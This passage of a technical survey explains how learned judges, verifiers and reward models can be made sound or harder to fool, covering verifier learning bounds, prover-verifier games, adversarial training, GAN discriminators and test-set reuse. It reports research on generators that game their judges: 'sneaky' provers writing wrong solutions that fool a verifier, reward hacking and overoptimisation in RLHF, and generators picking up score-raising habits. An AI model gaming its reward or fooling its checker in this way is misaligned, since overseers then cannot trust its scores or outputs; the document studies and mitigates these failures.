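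They also measured how much selection loses when no sound judge is available. With one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts, it produced at least one correct patch for 79.0% of them, according to the benchmark's hidden tests. A perfect judge would have picked a correct patch for the full 79.0%, while learned judges did so for 76.4%.

### Learning a sound judge

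Most reasoning is in ordinary language, which no kernel can check, so judges of it have to learn from examples. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out when a learned judge can be sound. Their judge reads a solution step by step and rejects it at the first step it considers invalid. They assume that the learner chooses this judge from a fixed collection H that contains a perfect one.

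A "simple" verifier only has to be right about most solutions from one fixed distribution. The learner receives m labelled solutions and picks any judge in H that agrees with all the labels. A judge with an error rate of at least ε agrees with m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding this up over all the judges in H shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no such judge survives if

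m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln |H| + ln(1/δ) ).

For 10^30 possible judges, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, about 7,400 labelled solutions are enough.

A search can undo this guarantee. If the judge rejects the fifth step, the generator will try different fifth steps until one passes, so the final solution no longer comes from the distribution that supplied the examples.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier. On most problems, it has to accept the known correct solutions and reject every faulty one, including those unlike anything in its training data. They first assume that each problem has only a few correct solutions and that a reliable source supplies all of them. The learner then does the following:

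1. For each training problem, arrange the correct solutions in a tree that branches wherever they differ.
2. At every point in the tree, list each possible next step that leaves it, and label that step as wrong.
3. Pick any judge in H that accepts the whole tree and rejects all the steps that leave it.

This covers every faulty solution to a training problem, because each one leaves the tree at some step, and the judge rejects it there. The formula for m also applies to new problems, except that m now counts problems, so 7,400 problems with all their correct solutions would be enough in the example.

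The error rate now applies to problems as well. If it is 1%, the judge has no false accepts on 99% of problems, so a user can sample a million solutions to any of those as safely as one. For a simple verifier with the same error rate, the bound N · e reaches 1 at 100 samples and guarantees nothing from then on.

However, the method needs very many wrong examples. If a solution has 20 steps, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, there are about 20,000 ways to depart from a single correct solution. If each step is a sentence of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible steps, which is too many to list.

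The judge also treats any solution that isn't on the list as faulty, even a valid one. A judge this strict can replace the generator. If each problem has one listed solution, you can try possible first steps until the judge accepts one, then possible second steps, and so on, much as the satisfiability search does. With 20 steps and 1,000 possibilities for each, this takes at most 20,000 questions. Learning such a judge is therefore about as hard as learning to solve the problems. A judge that only has to reject faulty solutions once they are complete can be much simpler. For instance, checking a satisfying assignment by substitution is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard even if the formula has only one.

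Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. For these, Balcan and colleagues assume that the learner sees one random correct solution per problem and no wrong ones. Their algorithm keeps every judge in H that accepts all the examples, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining judges do. The perfect judge is always among them, so the algorithm never accepts a faulty solution to any problem. It can only reject too much. To accept at least a share 1 − η of correct solutions on a share 1 − ε of problems, it needs at most about

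( |H| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / (ηε)

examples. This number grows with |H| itself instead of its logarithm. With only 1,000 possible judges, η and ε at 10% and 99% confidence, it comes to about 70,000 examples. With 10^30 judges, it is out of reach.

In the worst case, no learner can avoid this growth. Suppose all possible solutions to a problem fall into |H| groups, and every group is correct except one. Each correct example rules out only its own group as the incorrect one. After |H|/4 examples, at least three-quarters of the groups could still be the incorrect one, and a judge that accepts half of all correct solutions has to accept solutions from many of those groups.

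The algorithm needs far fewer examples if the possible judges have a suitable structure. Suppose there are n possible rules of inference, and a solution is correct if it uses only valid ones. There are 2ⁿ possible judges, one for each set of valid rules. The algorithm accepts a solution if every rule in it has appeared in some correct example, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to n.

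All these guarantees assume that H contains a perfect judge. Nobody can promise this for neural networks, and nobody can consult every network that fits the training data. Developers can approximate the algorithm by accepting an answer only if several trained judges all accept it, but Kohli's study showed that the judges can share a mistake. The first kind of trustable verifier also needs its problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems. If a generator writes its own problems, it may drift towards the 1% of problems on which the judge is unreliable.

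### Generators that supply their own evidence

A developer can use a simple, sound judge and train the generator to provide evidence that this judge can check, instead of learning to judge arbitrary answers. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum take this approach in *Models that prove their own correctness*, a 2024 paper that Balcan and colleagues cite.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, a model might answer 6 and give the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6 as evidence. The judge confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answers 3 instead, it can't supply a matching equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

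The judge's soundness is proven for every input and every model, however the model was trained. In the general version, the judge may ask the model several random questions, as in the test for graphs with secretly shuffled labels, and a wrong answer then has a small chance of passing. Amit and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that their training method produces a model that can usually convince the judge. In experiments, a small transformer learned to do this for greatest common divisors. If a model can't prove its answer, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

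In a prover–verifier game, the judge, called the verifier, is itself a trained model. The prover learns to produce answers and evidence that convince the verifier, and the verifier learns to accept only correct answers. In 2021, Anil and colleagues proved that some versions of the game have equilibria in which the verifier is reliable. In an equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium, although the verifiers in the study's experiments did learn robust rules.

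Kirchner and colleagues later applied the idea to language models on school mathematics problems. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that a small verifier accepts and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that fool it. During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time also became better at judging the helpful provers' solutions. These results come from the particular provers in the experiment, and no theorem extends them to a stronger prover or a new kind of trick.

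## Training the judge on the outputs that fool it

If no sound judge is available, a developer can try to make a learned one harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by turning the judge's mistakes into training data:

1. Search for outputs that the judge accepts, for instance with best-of-n, by training a generator against the judge, or by paying people to look for them.
2. Check the accepted outputs by the true standard.
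3. Add the wrong ones to the judge's training data, labelled as wrong, and retrain it.
4. Search again, this time against the new judge.

Each round requires a search, a batch of labels and a training run, and finding each false accept takes more labels as the judge improves. Collecting 1,000 false accepts takes about 10,000 labels if one in ten accepted outputs is wrong, and about a million if one in 1,000 is wrong.

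In practice, the loop has converged when a new search finds almost no false accepts. If 3,000 outputs in a row are correct, for example, we can be about 95% confident that the share of wrong ones is below one in 1,000, but only for the kind of search that produced them. A stronger search may still fool the judge. Gutfreund and colleagues proved that if P ≠ NP, a stronger search can always fool an efficient SAT solver, however many rounds of retraining the solver has had.

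### Images that fool a classifier

An image classifier assigns an image a confidence score for each class in a fixed list. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used such classifiers as judges for an evolutionary search. The search altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class.

One classifier recognised handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. Within 50 generations, the search found images that looked like television static but that the classifier accepted with 99.99% confidence, for every digit. A second classifier, AlexNet, sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and was right 57% of the time. Changing single pixels worked less well against it, reaching a median confidence of 22% after 20,000 generations. When the search instead evolved small programs that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88%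 after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs. Most of these images were unrecognisable, but many had some feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. A classifier only has to tell baseballs from the other 999 classes, which it can do without learning what else a baseball looks like.

Nguyen and colleagues then put the fooling images into an extra class, retrained the classifier and searched for new ones. For digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference, even though fooling images made up a quarter of the training data by the end. For photographs, a single round cut the classifier's median confidence in fooling images from 88% to 12%.

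That second result is weaker than it looks. The researchers also gave the retrained classifier 70 recognisable images that people made with the same kind of drawing program, and it put 45 of them in the class for fooling images. It had learned to detect the program's style, so the result is little evidence of how it would do against images made in another way.

### Robust classifiers

For images, there is a cheaper way to get labelled attacks. A tiny change to the pixels of a dog photograph leaves it a photograph of a dog, so nobody has to check the label again. Ordinary training minimises the average error L(x, y) on images x with labels y. Robust training minimises

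average over (x, y) of the largest L(x + δ, y) for any small change δ.

For each image, the training program looks for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed image with the original label. It repeats both steps throughout training.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a classifier trained in this way to generate images. They started from a blurry random image, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of one class, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the classifier's confidence in that class, within a limit on the total change. The resulting images were varied and recognisable. The classifier correctly labelled only 45% of photographs, fewer than AlexNet, so ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which judge could drive a search.

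Two measures of image quality give conflicting results. On the Inception Score, where higher is better, these images got 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, they got 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier assigns the images to classes with high confidence. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are in effect attacks on a classifier, and such attacks often work on other classifiers too. The search may therefore have raised the Inception Score partly by fooling the classifier used to compute it.

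The 2014 and 2019 experiments also differ in their starting images and search methods, so robust training may not fully explain the difference in their results. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) provides a closer comparison. A diffusion model makes an image by gradually removing noise, and a classifier can steer it at each step. With the same random start and class, a robust classifier led to better images than an ordinary one.

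A small change is harder to define usefully for language, because adding the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong. Developers of language judges therefore have to pay for labels or find a substitute for them.

### A judge and a generator trained together

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the loop runs continuously. The judge, called the discriminator, learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. No one has to label the examples by hand, because the developer knows which ones were generated.

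Let p(x) be the probability of example x in the real data and g(x) its probability under the generator. The discriminator sees equal numbers of both and gives x a probability D of being real. Its standard training objective for that example is to maximise

p(x) · log D + g(x) · log(1 − D).

At the maximum, the derivative p(x)/D − g(x)/(1 − D) is zero, so D = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), and therefore

D / (1 − D) = p(x) / g(x).

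An ideal discriminator thus gives the density ratio p(x)/g(x) between the real data and the generator's output. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) uses this ratio to correct the generator. Let M be its largest value. If you keep each generated example with probability p(x) / (M · g(x)), then the chance of generating x and keeping it is g(x) · p(x) / (M · g(x)) = p(x)/M. The kept examples therefore have exactly the distribution of the real data, and each takes M draws on average.

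Suppose the real data are half cats and half dogs, and the generator draws too few dogs and some meaningless blurs:

| Image | Real data | Generator | Ideal D | D / (1 − D) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| Dog | 50% | 30% | 0.625 | 1.67 | 100% |
| Blur | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Of 100 generated images, the filter keeps 30 cats and 30 dogs. A fixed threshold that accepts images with D ≥ 0.5 would also remove the blurs but keep 50 cats and 30 dogs.

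Real discriminators fall short of this ideal because they are neural networks trained on limited data, so D is only an estimate. A discriminator that fitted its data perfectly would accept only the training images themselves. M is also unknown, so Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 samples. M can be very large. If an image has 100 independent features and the ratio reaches 1.1 for each, M is about 14,000. In their experiment on photographs, 98.9% of samples initially had less than a one in 10,000 chance of acceptance. They raised these chances by introducing a constant, but the exact guarantee no longer holds with this change.

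The filter still helped. In a test with 25 clusters of points, it raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters. On photographs, it raised the Inception Score from 62 to 76. However, no filter can supply what the generator never produces, such as horses in the example. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) therefore uses the discriminator to modify samples instead of only rejecting them.

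A discriminator also judges only whether an example resembles the real data, and only in comparison with the current generator's outputs. If the generator became perfect, the ideal discriminator would output 0.5 for every example and be useless for judging any other generator.

Researchers have recently applied the same scheme to language models. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge that learns to tell reference answers from generated ones provides the only reward. If the judge became too good too early, it would give nearly every generated answer a score close to zero, and the generator would have little to learn from. Training therefore skips some of the judge's updates, though never too many in a row. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps a program that checks correctness and uses a discriminator for qualities that no program can check.

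### A filter for story continuations

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, ran the loop with people as the attackers. A language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject every continuation that injured a character. The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets. Three rounds of attacks followed:

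1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that still passed.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

The final classifier was harder to attack, but no clear improvement appeared on ordinary outputs:

| | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
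|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious test snippets missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Injurious outputs that pass the filter | 3.0 in 100,000 | 2.2 in 100,000 |

The figures in the last row are estimates from about 100,000 snippets, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. At a failure rate of three in 100,000, a test of this size yields only about three failures, too few to detect even a halving of the rate.

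The low failure rate came mainly from a strict threshold. The filter rejected anything with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. This also removed about a quarter of the harmless snippets, but people rated the remaining continuations about as highly as unfiltered ones.

The last row matters most for filtering random outputs, but the attack times are more relevant to training a generator against the classifier. Doubling those times isn't much protection, since a generator can search for far longer than a contractor. The contractors also mostly found borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implies. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still get explicit, severe injuries past the final classifier. They later suspected that the classifier had partly learned the signs of the contractors' rewrites, much as the photograph classifier had learned the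 style of a drawing program.

The loop needed a lot of computing and labour for such a simple task. Training the four classifiers, one for each stage, took 100 runs, each 12 hours long on one graphics processor (GPU), as well as the work of more than 100 labellers.

### Refreshing a reward model

Reward models can go through the same loop, with the generator as the attacker. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. In each round, the latest generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new generator.

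In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved about 200 units of KL divergence from the original. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at larger divergences. Most of the benefit came by the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Reward models trained on the data from all rounds did better than those trained on the latest round alone, so old mistakes are worth keeping in the training data. Restarting the generator from the original model each round was also safer, because a generator that continued from its previous version often couldn't recover from what it had learned under an earlier, worse judge. These generators had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

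Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for failures more aggressively by training a language model to write answers that the target reward model rated above average and a second reward model rated very low. Human judges found the answers worse than ordinary ones in 79 to 100% of cases, depending on which of three leading reward models was the target. Training a generator for too long against the same targets produced such answers only 18 to 24% of the time.

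The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad ones. Adding more made the generators worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and they ended the loop. Generators trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they declined. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The reward model's score on the RewardBench test set rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that benchmark would hardly have revealed the difference.

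This version of the loop uses the second reward model in step 2 in place of a true standard. If both reward models overrate the same bad answer, the attack never finds it. A failed attack shows only that the judge resists that attack.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, a complete new training run against the repaired judge. The judge was a reward model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer in a counselling conversation. A generator trained against it picked up habits such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". The researchers built about 15,000 pairs in which a reply with such a habit lost to one without, added them to the original 30,000 pairs and retrained the reward model.

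The judge's accuracy on the test set rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. On a separate counselling benchmark, the next generator again improved at first and then declined while its reward kept rising, and most of its recurring faults were new. But no psychologist had judged the added pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what effect fresh expert labels would have had.

Baldo and colleagues got better results by correcting the reward model's scores during training, without changing the model itself. Every five steps, a large language model reads a sample of recent outputs and can describe one new habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every output for the listed habits, and the output loses half a point for each one found. Late in training, the average score on a counselling benchmark was 3.84, compared with 3.39 for the reward model alone. On a creative writing task,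 the scores were 60.8 and 56.0. The method can stop a habit from spreading but can't prevent it from appearing. The language model that described the habits also scored the counselling benchmark, so that comparison isn't fully independent.

Other recent methods shorten the loop in different ways:

- *CoRe* (2026) continually retrains the reward model for a video generator on the generator's current samples.
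- *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit the reward model and another to detect the exploits.
- In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names a requirement that an answer probably violates, and an outside checker decides whether it does. Both the critic and the generator learn from the verdict.

Only the last of these descriptions includes an outside check on every disputed answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that without outside human data, a judge and a generator that adapt to each other can converge on a form of reward hacking that neither exposes.

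### Using the same test set again

A developer who runs several rounds will be tempted to check whether the judge has improved by using the same labelled test set after each one. A developer who makes choices based on those results is optimizing the judge against the test set, much as the generator is optimized against the judge.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and 1,000 judges decide every answer by coin flip. The best judge will score about 55%. A developer who learns only whether each judge scored above 50% can get a much higher score by reversing the verdicts of those that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 1,000. The combined judge scores about 79% on the test set but is still right only half the time on new answers.

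How many labels a test needs depends on how many different judges the developer could end up with. To be 95% confident that the measured accuracy is within five percentage points of the truth for all of K judges, a standard bound requires

n ≥ (ln K + ln 40) / 0.005

labelled answers. One judge needs about 740 answers, and 1,000 judges chosen in advance need only about 2,100. But if the developer asks 100 yes-or-no questions about the test set and lets each answer influence the next step, there are up to 2^100 possible final judges, and the bound rises to 14,600. This follows an argument by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*: the fewer bits the test set gives away, the longer it stays reliable.

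The reusable holdout puts a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the test set. The developer submits a judge, and the program compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, the program reports only that. If they differ, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added, so that no single test answer has much influence on the result.

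The number of questions that the program can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this condition as a limitation. A person who compares a few dozen judges on a large test set is unlikely to overfit too many times, but an automated search over many variants could.

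The guarantee covers new answers from the same distribution as the test set. Retraining changes which answers fool the judge, so the false accepts from one round are a poor test for the next. A reusable holdout is therefore best for comparing several candidate judges within a round, and each new round needs newly selected and labelled outputs. The counselling reward model's accuracy of 78.61% may well have been measured correctly, but on replies from before the new generator had learned its own ways to raise the score.
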